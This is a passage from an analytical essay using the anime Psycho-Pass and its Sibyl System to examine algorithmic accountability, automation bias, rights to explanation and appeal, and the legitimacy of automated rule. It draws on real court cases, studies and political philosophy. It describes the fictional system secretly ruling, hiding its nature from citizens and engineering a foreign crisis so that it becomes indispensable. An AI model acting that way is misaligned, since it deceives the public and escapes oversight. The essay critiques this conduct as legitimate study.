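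The same may be true of many real systems. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies to Danaher that many of them use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complicated ones. In 2018, Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published a rule that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, the American risk tool. It flags men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. A defendant could learn this rule in a minute, so keeping COMPAS secret doesn't seem to make its predictions much more accurate.

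### The prisoner who asked how his score worked

Eric Loomis asked a Wisconsin court more or less the driver's question. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

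According to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, COMPAS considers facts as personal as the relationship between a defendant's parents. Its maker, Northpointe, treated how it weighs them as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company calculated it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind his COMPAS score and that his sentence would have been the same without it. Lee (2025), in *Is Justice Just Data?*, a law student's essay on *Psycho-Pass*, recounts the court's conditions that judges must receive warnings about the tool's limits and may not base a sentence on the score alone. Lee finds it contradictory to admit that a tool is opaque and possibly biased and then allow it anyway. Justice Shirley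 Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The ruling distinguishes between the facts the program uses and the weight it gives them. Loomis could have corrected the mistake if a clerk had recorded too many arrests, but he had no way to argue that the program gave too much weight to his age. The bus driver is worse off, because the facts in his case are readings of his own mind, which he can't check against any record. Loomis also had a lawyer, a judge who knew other things about him and a right of appeal.

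A federal judge in Texas was more sympathetic to a group of Houston teachers in 2017. Their school district used a private company's secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The judge let their lawsuit proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test.

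### The right to an explanation

In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. According to *The contractual vacuum*, the court held that SyRI breached the right to private life because its workings were not transparent or foreseeable enough.

The same year, the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over their use of facial recognition in public places. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. Its manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, but the court said that commercial secrecy did not release the police from their duty to check. So even the people who use a system may be unable to see how it works, like the officers who carry Dominators.

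The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* describes people's rights when such decisions are allowed. They should be able to get information about how their data is processed, ask a human to intervene and challenge the outcome.

In February 2025, the EU's highest court explained what this information must include. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of her credit score. The court held that she had a right to learn which of her data the scoring company had used and how. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. That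 kind of explanation would suit the bus driver. Sibyl might tell him that he would have scored 80 without the signs of grief.

The EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions.

The driver could not rely on the GDPR, however, because it does not cover police work. A separate EU directive does, and it forbids basing decisions that seriously affect people solely on automated processing, unless a law permits this and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A human being pulls the trigger of every Dominator, but by that test the decision could still count as automated if the officer adds nothing to Sibyl's number.

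### The officer who pulls the trigger

In the first episode, Akane tells Masaoka not to shoot Chika Shimazu, the hostage, and later stuns Kogami to stop him from killing her, which his Dominator allows. Ginoza then stuns Shimazu "without question", according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, and tells Akane to report on how she handled the mission. All three experienced officers treat Shimazu's Crime Coefficient as settling the matter, and only Akane, the newcomer, considers how it got so high.

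Danaher borrows some terms from the debate about military drones. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a person's command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts by itself and nobody can stop it. The Dominator has a human in the loop, since it never fires by itself. But these terms describe who has the power to act, and someone can have that power without thinking about how to use it.

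The weapon announces the reading and the mode aloud, then tells the officer to aim calmly at the target. She decides only whether to fire.

That decision involves judgment only if something besides the number could change it. Akane knows that Okura has abused Shimazu, sees that Shimazu is terrified, and knows that terror passes. Someone in an office who saw only the figure 300 on a screen would have no basis for deciding whether to press a button.

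Experiments suggest that people often follow automated advice even when they have better evidence in front of them. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed doing. When the computer missed a problem, its users noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it prompted them to do something the gauges showed was wrong, they usually did it.

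Professionals also follow wrong suggestions from AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, people choosing between job applicants followed a severely racially biased AI about 90% of the time.

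Other evidence is less discouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided which teacher's contract not to renew. Participants were no more likely to follow a score from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment they followed a low score more often when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, but this did not recur in a later experiment with civil servants. If that pattern is real, it may also apply to officers using the Dominator, because Ginoza tells Akane before her first mission not to think of latent criminals as "human like us".

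Judges sometimes ignore scores. After a 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score before deciding on bail, they released somewhat more defendants at first, but Megan Stevenson found that they drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. Judges have their own information about a case, long experience and the authority to disagree. Inspectors have much less of all three, and are usually already pointing a gun at the target when they first meet. Siddiqui describes inspectors as conditioned to trust Sibyl's judgment.

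The closest real counterpart to Sibyl may be Lavender, a military system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence sources told the magazine that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that he was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the sources are right, the officers who approved those strikes exercised very little judgment of their own.

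### Would a reason help the officer?

According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, experts who use a model without understanding its logic cannot catch its failures and come to rely on it too much. The first episode might have gone differently if the Dominator had also told officers that Shimazu's reading had climbed steeply in the last few minutes, mostly because of fear. Masaoka, Kogami and Ginoza would all have had a reason to wait.

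But explanations don't always make people more careful. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with or without an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. An officer who hears "300, severe aggression" may only feel surer about shooting. Information that could count against the score, such as how quickly it had changed, would be most useful to her.

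### An explanation is not an appeal

The driver could get a full explanation and still have no way to change anything. An official might visit him, show him that grief accounted for 40 of his 120 points, and leave. This would partly meet Danaher's demand for understanding but not his demand for participation.

The driver could also challenge his score without understanding the method if Sibyl had to scan him again a month later and free him if the reading was normal. A patient who doubts a blood test can likewise ask for another without knowing any chemistry.

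A new scan would correct a temporary reading but not a mistake in the method. If Sibyl always gives too much weight to grief, it will do so in every scan while the driver is grieving. To challenge that rule, he needs to know that grief counts and be able to ask why it should. An explanation is therefore most valuable when somebody can act on his objection.

Danaher describes a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that would combine the two. People singled out by a predictive system would receive notice, get a hearing where they could examine the evidence and logic behind the prediction, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge. In a sense, the driver receives notice when he is stunned, but he gets no hearing, and Sibyl has no judge to whom he could appeal. In the second season, Kamui demands that something judge Sibyl itself, which raises a further problem left to a later section.

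Appeals would also help Sibyl. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* compares complaints from people harmed by an algorithm to fire alarms, without which the system loses feedback that could correct it. Sibyl needs this feedback because it rarely finds out when it has detained a harmless person. If hundreds of mourners appealed and their readings later returned to normal, Sibyl would learn something about grief that its own records don't show.

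The timing of an objection also matters. The driver could still benefit from a hearing after his arrest, but a Dominator in Eliminator mode kills its target, so someone with a reading of 300 needs the chance to object before the shot. Shimazu had that chance for a few minutes, and only because Akane was willing to stun a colleague.

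## Do peace and public acceptance give Sibyl a right to rule?

Even if Sibyl explained every score and let everyone appeal, its citizens could still ask why Sibyl should be the one to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) borrow a distinction from Lazar between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Explanations and appeals improve how Sibyl uses its power, and peace is a good thing to use it for, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that neither justifies Sibyl holding that power. Similarly, you might manage a friend's money better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to take over her finances.

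A friend who wastes her savings mostly hurts herself, though. If Sibyl fell, a lot of people might die.

### Sibyl's case

Japan has stayed at peace while the rest of the world has fallen into war. According to *Mindless happiness*, its population is about a tenth of what it was in the twenty-first century, most people live in crowded towns, and machines in the countryside grow hyper-oats, a genetically modified crop that feeds everybody. Few governments could keep such a country fed and at peace, and Sibyl also gives its people safe streets and jobs. SF Encyclopedia sums this up in the utilitarian phrase "greatest happiness for the greatest number".

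Another argument for Sibyl's rule is what happened when it briefly lost control. Makishima's helmets only fooled the scanners, yet ordinary citizens were soon killing each other in the streets. A critic might answer that people who have never had to keep order were bound to be bad at it, so Sibyl caused some of the helplessness it protects them from. But even if it did, they would still be helpless when it fell.

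Even the brains have some advantages as rulers. Human politicians may take bribes, chase votes or promote their relatives, whereas Sibyl's members have no property or careers to protect, and none of them decides alone. They do still have some personal ties, since Misako Togane's son is an Enforcer. Every government also has to decide what to do with people its rules don't fit, and Sibyl tells Akane that it can "entrust management of the system to those who deviate from the system."

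Sibyl also makes the larger claims that it has achieved "a logical society" and "the ultimate happiness sought by the rational human mind" (quoted in Evangelista, 2020, *The Law and The People*). These are hard to believe, since the country locks up guitarists. But a defender needs to argue only that life under Sibyl is much better for most people than it would be under any likely replacement.

### What Akane concedes

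Akane hears this case in "Where Justice Lies", when Sibyl reveals the brains to her. According to Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 20* (2013), Sibyl asks whether she wishes for a world without it. She is horrified, especially because some of the people who judge her society committed worse crimes than Makishima, but she doesn't say yes. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Place Where Justice Is Found*, she sees the system as necessary but not as justified.

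Animetics' *First Reactions* (2013) points out that Sibyl can safely tell Akane everything because the riots have already convinced her that the country depends on it. Exposing it would risk the order she joined the police to protect. Before she agrees to help, she debates the decision in her head with people she has known, including her murdered friend Yuki.

People can need a ruler without owing it obedience. Imagine a hijacker who has thrown the pilots out of a plane and is now the only person on board who can land it. The passengers need him and would be foolish to attack him in the air, but he has no right to be in the cockpit, and they can have him arrested once the plane lands. Similarly, Akane's concession gives her a reason to leave Sibyl in place for now, but it doesn't give Sibyl a right to stay.

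Sibyl has also made itself harder to replace. The universities are gone, the state bans the study of history, and no courts could take over from the Dominators. The whole population lives on one crop, hyper-oats, and Makishima's last plan is to starve the country by turning the virus that protects the oats against them. Angry Anime Bitches remark that the laboratory controlling the virus has only old-fashioned locks. Removing the alternatives makes Sibyl more necessary, but it doesn't make its rule more justified.

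### Acceptance is not permission

Most citizens accept Sibyl, and many social scientists would call it legitimate for that reason alone. Stone and Mittelstadt call this *descriptive* legitimacy and trace the usage to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on people's belief in it. Descriptive legitimacy helps to predict whether an institution will last, and it can force rulers to behave better, because they need support. But someone who calls facial recognition by the police illegitimate is making a claim about whether it is justified, not about how many people accept it.

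People's beliefs about who deserves power are sometimes wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, companies that the public thought respectable until their misconduct came out. They think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems because people stop questioning institutions they use every day, computers look objective, and owners often keep the workings private. Citizens of Sibyl's Japan pass its scanners every day, believe the system is a neutral machine and cannot look inside it.

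Some citizens may not want to know the risks of relying on Sibyl. In the seventeenth episode, Kogami tells Akane that people noticed these risks "but pretended that they hadn't", because otherwise they couldn't have kept their sanity. According to *Mindless happiness*, the lead writer, Urobuchi, described the setting as a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Sibyl decides what history people can read and hides what it is, so most of its popularity fails Williams's test.

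Approval polls would be misleading too. Suppose that 80 people in a town of 100 are happy with Sibyl and 20 resent it. Resentment is stressful, so some of the 20 will have clouded Hues. If Sibyl confines 10 of them, a poll of everyone still free would show 89% approval (80 of 90), up from 80%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

El Salvador shows how much real support a government can win this way. Since March 2022, it has detained more than 80,000 people under emergency powers meant to break the street gangs. The official murder rate, among the highest in the world in 2015, fell to about 2 per 100,000 in 2024, and President Nayib Bukele won re-election that year with over 80% of the vote. He has also said that the state has released about 8,000 innocent detainees. It would be arrogant to dismiss the support of people who can now walk home safely, but their support doesn't determine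 what the government owed the 8,000. It is also hard to know how many critics there are, because in a 2025 poll by the Central American University in San Salvador, most people thought that criticising the government could have consequences such as arrest.

### Hobbes and the price of protection

Protection might justify a ruler even if popularity can't. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war in the British Isles. He argued that people live in a state of war without a common power to keep them in awe, so they have good reason to authorise a sovereign. They then owe it obedience only as long as it can protect them. How the sovereign came to power matters little to Hobbes, who thought that even a promise made to a conqueror out of fear is binding.

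Siddiqui compares Sibyl to this bargain, with the war-torn world before Sibyl as the state of war. The comparison favours Sibyl because Hobbes does not require elections, lets the ruler decide what peace requires, and thinks almost any government is better than none. He would also sympathise with Akane's fear of what would follow if Sibyl fell.

Hobbes's bargain doesn't cover everyone, however. People accept a sovereign in order to stay alive, so Hobbes thought nobody could promise not to resist someone who comes to kill, wound or imprison them. On this view, Okura does nothing wrong by running from a Dominator, though he did wrong by kidnapping a woman. Hobbes also thought that a captive owes obedience if the victor trusts him with his liberty, but that a captive in chains owes nothing and may escape if he can. Yayoi therefore had no duty to stay in her cell, but she may have acquired a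 duty to obey when Sibyl let her out to become an Enforcer.

Hobbes also held that punishing an innocent subject breaks the law of nature, because it does the commonwealth no good. By that standard, much of what Sibyl does to latent criminals is wrong, unless Sibyl can show that confinement isn't punishment. But Hobbes gives them no remedy, since the sovereign answers to God for such wrongs and its subjects may not depose it.

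Hobbes, however, wrote that nothing is law where the lawgiver cannot be known, and that a sovereign should not let people be "ignorant, or misinformed" about the grounds of its rights, because misinformed people are easily led into rebellion. Sibyl's subjects think they have authorised a machine. Makishima's raid on the tower is roughly the danger Hobbes had in mind.

### Raz and the mountain guide

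Joseph Raz, whose man-in-the-pit example appeared earlier, thought that an authority has to serve the people who obey it. A hiker caught in fog has good reason to get down the mountain alive. If she is more likely to do so by following a guide than by choosing her own way at each fork, the guide has authority over her about the route. Raz called this the normal justification thesis. The guide's orders must rest on reasons the hiker already has, and she should follow the orders instead of weighing those reasons again herself.

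Like Hobbes, Raz doesn't require a vote, and some of what Sibyl does passes his test easily. Most people have reason to look after their mental health and not to hurt anyone. If a scanner detects that a man is close to breaking down before he realizes it, he will probably do better by following its instruction to go to therapy. The same might be true of career advice, if it were accurate enough.

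But this kind of authority varies with the person and the subject. The guide has no authority over whom the hiker marries, or over her route if she knows the mountain better than he does. Akane often knows better than Sibyl in this way. She does better by her own judgement than by Sibyl's when she spares Shimazu, and she would have done better against Makishima if she had trusted what she could see him doing. A less perceptive Inspector might do better by obeying. Raz's account therefore can't justify what Sibyl most wants, which is the same authority over everyone about everything.

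Raz also thought that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to get right. Choosing a husband or wife is the obvious example, and Sibyl advises on that too.

Another difficulty is that much of Sibyl's rule doesn't consist of orders. The grieving bus driver who scores 120 has no instruction to follow; officers just stun him. We can use Raz's test to judge whether the officers should obey Sibyl when it unlocks the trigger, but not to show that Sibyl is doing the driver a service.

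In a 2006 article, Raz added that an authority has to be knowable. People benefit from following it only if they have reliable grounds for thinking that they should. Suppose the hiker follows a stranger because he is wearing a guide's badge. The badge is stolen, but he has lived on the mountain for years and gets her down safely. She was lucky that he knew the way, because the stolen badge was not a reliable reason to trust him. If he had already led hundreds of hikers down safely, she would have had a sound reason to trust him even with a stolen badge.

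Sibyl's defenders can say that its citizens are like those later hikers, because they have years of safe streets as evidence. That would be a good answer if the citizens could see the whole record, but they don't know that Chief Kasei killed Kagari or what Sibyl did abroad. According to Siddiqui, the film *First Guardian* shows Sibyl's complicity in genocide, which Sibyl excuses as necessary for peace.

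### Estlund's question to the expert

David Estlund, whose objection to rule by experts was the model for Danaher's argument, asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows exactly what her patient should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund thinks that a government may use force on people only if it has a justification that would be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Qualified views are roughly the reasonable ones, so a reasonable person with a reasonable worry has a veto, but a racist who objects to living under a Black president does not.

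Part of Estlund's theory supports Sibyl's claim to rule. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses. Estlund argues that because refusing is wrong, it doesn't free the passenger from her authority. If the rest of the world is at war and only Sibyl can keep the country at peace, perhaps Japan's citizens would also be wrong to refuse Sibyl's authority, and then it would hardly matter whether anyone had asked for their consent.

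But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. Siddiqui observes that Sibyl always describes its just and peaceful society as something still to be achieved, because Sibyl would have no reason to exist once that society arrived. Estlund's example therefore does not support Sibyl's claim to rule indefinitely.

The other problem is who Sibyl's members are. Some philosophers have suggested giving educated citizens extra votes. Estlund imagines someone objecting that educated people might share an unnoticed bias that does more harm than their education does good. He thinks the objector doesn't have to prove this, as long as a reasonable person could suspect it. Sibyl's members come from a far narrower group than university graduates. Their minds all stay calm whatever they do, so one could reasonably wonder whether they understand fear. Sibyl scored the terrified Shimazu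 as though she were a killer, which is some evidence that they don't.

Sibyl might reply that elected governments are no better, since most voters don't understand the policies they vote on. Bartek Chomanski's *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions* (2022) raises a related point about real governments. It reexamines Danaher's argument in light of research on how little voters and policymakers can be expected to know. Chomanski takes the threat to legitimacy seriously, but he also thinks governments have good reasons to rely on algorithms for support, and he looks for a way to reconcile the two.

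Chomanski's point weakens any argument against Sibyl that relies only on people's ignorance. Hardly anyone can follow a tax code either, but voters can throw out the government that wrote it, and they don't have to accept that some of their neighbours were born to rule them. Estlund defends democracy by claiming only that it makes better decisions than choosing at random would, and that no better method is acceptable to every reasonable person. Sibyl may make better decisions than a democracy, but it isn't acceptable to every reasonable person.

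### Could Sibyl say it out loud?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if you have to keep its principle secret because announcing it would turn everyone against you. This test still allows some secrets. As the philosopher David Luban has pointed out, the police can't publish the names of undercover officers, but they can openly defend the policy of having them.

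A surprising amount of Sibyl's rule passes Kant's publicity test. Citizens all know that scanners read them, that they can lose their freedom over a reading of 100 and that the police may shoot to kill, and they put up with it. Sibyl may pass more because the test is weak than because its rule is just. Kant himself warned that being able to announce a principle doesn't make it just, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything.

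Sibyl fails on the question of who judges. It would have to announce that its members are people whom the scanners cannot judge, that some of them are murderers, and that they judge everyone else. It has never done so, and it kills people who find out. Luban's refinement doesn't help, because Sibyl couldn't defend the secrecy openly either. If it said it had good reasons for hiding who its members are, it would give away most of the secret.

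John Rawls made publicity part of his idea of a just society. In *A Theory of Justice*, citizens of a well-ordered society accept the same principles of justice, know that the others accept them, and have good grounds for believing that their institutions satisfy them. A society that is calm because its members believe something false doesn't meet these conditions, however happy they are.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave the best-known defence of the opposite view. He thought it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, if openness would make people worse off. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that manages people who aren't supposed to understand what it is doing. Sibyl closely resembles such an elite. Its case for secrecy is strong in one respect,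 because a ruler who cared about people might well keep quiet for a while if the truth about the brains would set off riots like those over the helmets.

A danger of riots could justify secrecy only for a while. It would be a reason to prepare the public and break the news slowly, and Sibyl has had plenty of time to do that. Sibyl is also a poor judge of whether people could bear the truth, because it stands to lose everything if they learn it, and nobody in the story has checked its prediction. Most citizens might carry on as before once told, in which case Sibyl could pass Kant's test after all. Akane thinks the risk is too great, and her silence makes her partly responsible for the deception.

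### An election in Shambala Float

In *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, Akane tries to get real consent from the people Sibyl rules. She visits the war-torn Southeast Asia Union (SEAUn), led by Chairman Chuang Han. In Shambala Float, the capital, latent criminals wear collars that will inject them with poison if they disobey. The soldiers behave as they like because somebody has tampered with the scanners to make them ignore the army. When Akane's colleague Shion Karanomori resets the scanners, the security drones read the soldiers correctly and attack them.

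Akane confronts Han and finds that he is an artificial body under Sibyl's control, much like Chief Kasei. Sibyl admits that it engineered the events she has been investigating so that the country would need it. Akane demands that Han resign and hold a free and fair election, and Sibyl agrees. The next day Han says that a failed coup by one of his officers made him reconsider, and he steps down so that people can vote. In a scene after the credits, Kogami hears on the radio that Han is winning.

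Hobbes's bargain looks different when the protector causes the danger. In Japan, the danger outside was real and Sibyl seems to have had no part in starting it. In SEAUn, Sibyl arranged the disorder and then offered protection from it. The sociologist Charles Tilly compared many early European governments to protection rackets because they did the same. People in SEAUn may be right to obey Sibyl for their own safety, but they don't owe it obedience.

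At first, the election makes SEAUn's consent look better than Japan's, because Japanese citizens have never voted for Sibyl. David Hume argued in 1748 against treating people's decision to stay in a country as consent to its rule. He compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on the ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Leaving Japan would also be dangerous, since there are defence drones along its borders and a war beyond them.

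Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent requires people to have a reasonable alternative and to know enough to make a considered decision. The voters in SEAUn may have an alternative, if the other candidates are genuine, but they don't know that Han is a machine with Sibyl inside it.

How much that matters depends on what they are mistaken about, as two English cases illustrate. In 1998 the Court of Appeal quashed the assault convictions of a dentist who had gone on treating patients while suspended. The patients were wrong about her right to practise, but they knew who she was and got the treatment they had agreed to. In 2000 the court upheld the convictions of a man who had examined women's breasts, supposedly for medical research, after letting them think he had medical training. The women had agreed to a medical examination, but his examinations were not medical.

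Japan's citizens resemble the women in the second case. They think they are submitting to an impartial measurement, but they get a committee's opinion. SEAUn's voters are even further from consenting. They are choosing a man who doesn't exist, and they are mistaken about his qualifications, aims and identity.

The vote still has some value. Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic approval comes in degrees, depending on how close people get to having equal influence over the result. For elections to give people that influence, candidates need clear programmes, voters need information, and people must be able to challenge what the winners do. SEAUn's election falls badly short on information, since Akane didn't tell voters who was really on the ballot. But she did get them an election, and if Han's rule turns out cruel, they may be able to vote him out at the next one, which nobody in Japan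 can do to Sibyl.

### What an honest vote might approve

An honest version of Sibyl would tell people what it was and ask whether they accepted it. Stone and Mittelstadt don't think voters would need to understand the technology. A parliament decides who may sell insurance and under what rules, and leaves the pricing of each policy to the companies. In the same way, elected politicians could decide whether to have a Crime Coefficient at all, whether a score of 100 should lead to therapy or imprisonment, and whether any score should ever lead to death. Reasonable people will disagree about how many harmless people it is right to confine to stop one murder, and expertise can't settle that question.

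Recent surveys suggest that people would let such a system do some jobs but not govern. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in identifying crime suspects, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. The wording of the question seems to affect the answers. When IE University in Madrid asked in 2021 about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, 51% of Europeans were in favour, perhaps because the question prompted them to compare the algorithm with their politicians.

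People also attach conditions to their acceptance of AI. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in the UK said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against its decisions. In an earlier German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), people judged different ways of setting the European Union's budget. They considered decisions by AI alone less legitimate than decisions by politicians. When politicians and the AI worked together, people rated the quality of the process and the results about as highly as under the existing system. These findings concern descriptive legitimacy, so they can't show that any of these arrangements is right, but they suggest that people would be reluctant to agree to Sibyl if someone described it to them accurately.

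Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a minister. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders, a notorious source of corruption, and make them "100%" corruption-free. Diella appeared in parliament as a video of a woman in traditional dress and gave a short speech. The opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

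Diella does much less than its title suggests. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, helping people find services and obtain official documents. It isn't legally a minister, because Albania's constitution reserves that post for people eligible to sit in parliament. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. He said it would gradually take over tenders, but the government published little about how it would judge bids, and in the months after the announcement there were no public reports of Diella awarding a contract by itself.

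Rama therefore answers for Diella, and Albanians can vote him out. Sibyl is not accountable in this way. Both are presented to the public as incorruptible machines, but there are people behind them. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

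## Must a ruling system meet its own standard?

The Albanian official under house arrest faces the same courts as anyone else suspected of rigging a tender, but nobody can arrest Kozaburo Toma, whose murders ended Kogami's career as an Inspector, because he is now one of the minds that decide who in Japan is dangerous. The grieving bus driver, who lost his freedom over a score of 120, might well ask what Toma's score is and who checks it.

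### The offer to Makishima

During the riots, Akane knocks Makishima out at the top of Nona Tower. Kogami tells her to kill him, but she arrests him, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment*. In the next episode, Chief Kasei visits Makishima while he is on his way to the welfare ministry as a prisoner and says that she is Toma. Makishima knows the name because he had a hand in the murders Toma committed.

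Toma, a murderer whom no court has tried, explains that Sibyl has run for more than fifty years on linked human brains. Holthaus (2023), in *A Glitch in the System*, quotes his boast that this makes Japan "the only country on Earth to be ruled by law".

He then explains who can join. The members are all criminally asymptomatic, and they can look at human behaviour from outside, without sympathy or outrage. Makishima qualifies. If he joins, he will lose his body but live, and nobody will punish him for anything he has done. Otherwise, he can expect to die. Makishima refuses, smashes Kasei's artificial body with Toma inside, and escapes. TVEpGuides' *Iron Heart* adds that he calls Kogami briefly to tell him so.

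Later instalments show how little a candidate's wishes matter. Arata Shindo, an Inspector in the third season, is criminally asymptomatic and has done nothing wrong. His father hides this from Sibyl for years, and in *Providence* he hands over valuable research so that Sibyl will not take his son's brain. Azusawa, who worships Sibyl, asks to join at the end of *First Inspector*, but Sibyl turns him down because the scanners can read him.

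### Should the people a rule doesn't fit apply it to everyone else?

Sibyl's reasoning, which it repeats to Akane in "Where Justice Lies", amounts to this argument:

1. Any standard for judging people will fail to fit some of them.
2. Those people can apply the standard without fear or sympathy, because it has no hold on them.
3. A judge ought to be detached in that way.
4. So the people whom the standard doesn't fit should apply it to everybody else.

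The first premise is true, but the second confuses a standard with the instrument that measures it. A man whose body chemistry stops a breathalyser from detecting alcohol can still be drunk, and he still shouldn't drive. The scanner likewise can't detect Makishima's criminality, but the rule against cutting people's throats still applies to him.

The third premise is true only in one sense of "detached". We want a juror who doesn't know the defendant and won't gain from the verdict, but we don't usually look for one who is incapable of pity. A juror who has never been frightened may be worse at the job, since she has to judge what frightened people do.

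Even if unusual minds notice things that others miss, that only justifies having a few of them on the panel, and Sibyl's panel consists entirely of them. The way Sibyl finds them makes this worse. Before a crime, an asymptomatic killer looks the same as a harmless person with a calm reading, so asymptomatic people are most likely to come to Sibyl's attention through a crime. Shindo shows that some of them are gentle, but a system that recruits mostly from failed scans at crime scenes will end up with many murderers.

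Aparisi-França thinks the recruitment contradicts the way Sibyl treats everyone else. It values asymptomatic killers for what their brains could contribute and overlooks what they did, while it condemns ordinary people who haven't done anything yet. Sibyl is somewhat consistent, since it ignores past deeds in both cases, but it judges citizens by the harm they might do and recruits by the good they might do. If it judged Toma as it judges citizens, it would have given some weight to his likely victims.

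### The same rule, the same test and an outside judge

"Sibyl should meet its own standard" could mean at least three things. Take a police officer who speeds on her way home from work:

- She is under the same rule as other drivers if the speed limit applies to her.
- She faces the same test if the roadside camera reads her number plate like anyone else's.
- She has an outside judge if somebody other than her decides whether she pays the fine.

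A town can do one of these without the others. For example, the limit might apply to police officers whose number plates the cameras can't read, or the cameras might catch her but send the fine to her own desk.

Until 1995, the United States Congress exempted itself from many of the workplace laws it imposed on private employers. The Congressional Accountability Act then applied nearly a dozen of them to Congress, under much the same legal standards. It also set up a separate office to handle complaints and let staff take their cases to federal court. The laws would have been much less useful to staff if Congress had kept control of the complaints itself.

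If the Crime Coefficient measures how dangerous a person is to others, as Sibyl claims, then the rulers are the people who most need to pass the test. People who give a test don't always have to pass it themselves, and an optician who needs thick glasses can still test other people's eyes. But a dangerous person with power over the whole country is more of a threat than a dangerous ordinary citizen.

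Sibyl's defender has a good reply. The rule is that anyone who scores under 100 stays free, whatever they have done, and Toma scores under 100. Formally, then, he meets the same standard as the bus driver.

The French novelist Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Sibyl's equality is similar, because its members qualify for membership by being people the test can't read. Requiring rulers to take the same test as the ruled is meaningful only if the test works on both.

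### A man made of other people

Kirito Kamui survived a plane crash as a schoolboy, and surgeons rebuilt him with parts from the 184 other victims, including parts of seven brains. Scanners don't register him as a person, which makes him invisible in the city where he grew up. At the scene of one of his crimes, he writes "WC?" in blood, short for "What Color?", a question about Hue.

Over the season, Kamui works his way up to the people in charge. Early on, he captures an Inspector and takes one of her eyes, which lets him use a Dominator. One of his followers then takes hostages at a medical centre. Their fear raises their readings, and police from another unit arrive and kill them all, including a second Inspector, Risa Aoyanagi. Kamui learns from this that a Dominator will fire on an Inspector.

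He then hijacks an underground train with 500 people on it. Kasei orders Akane to kill him with explosives that would also kill the passengers. Akane looks for another way and decides to take him to Sibyl so that he can ask it his question.

Kamui presents Sibyl with a dilemma. If it can't judge a mind made of several people, like his, its claim to judge everyone is false. If it can, it can also judge itself, because it too is made of several people, and so it can't condemn him without facing judgment itself. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *What Color?* quotes him asking Kasei whether Sibyl can question "our color and your own".

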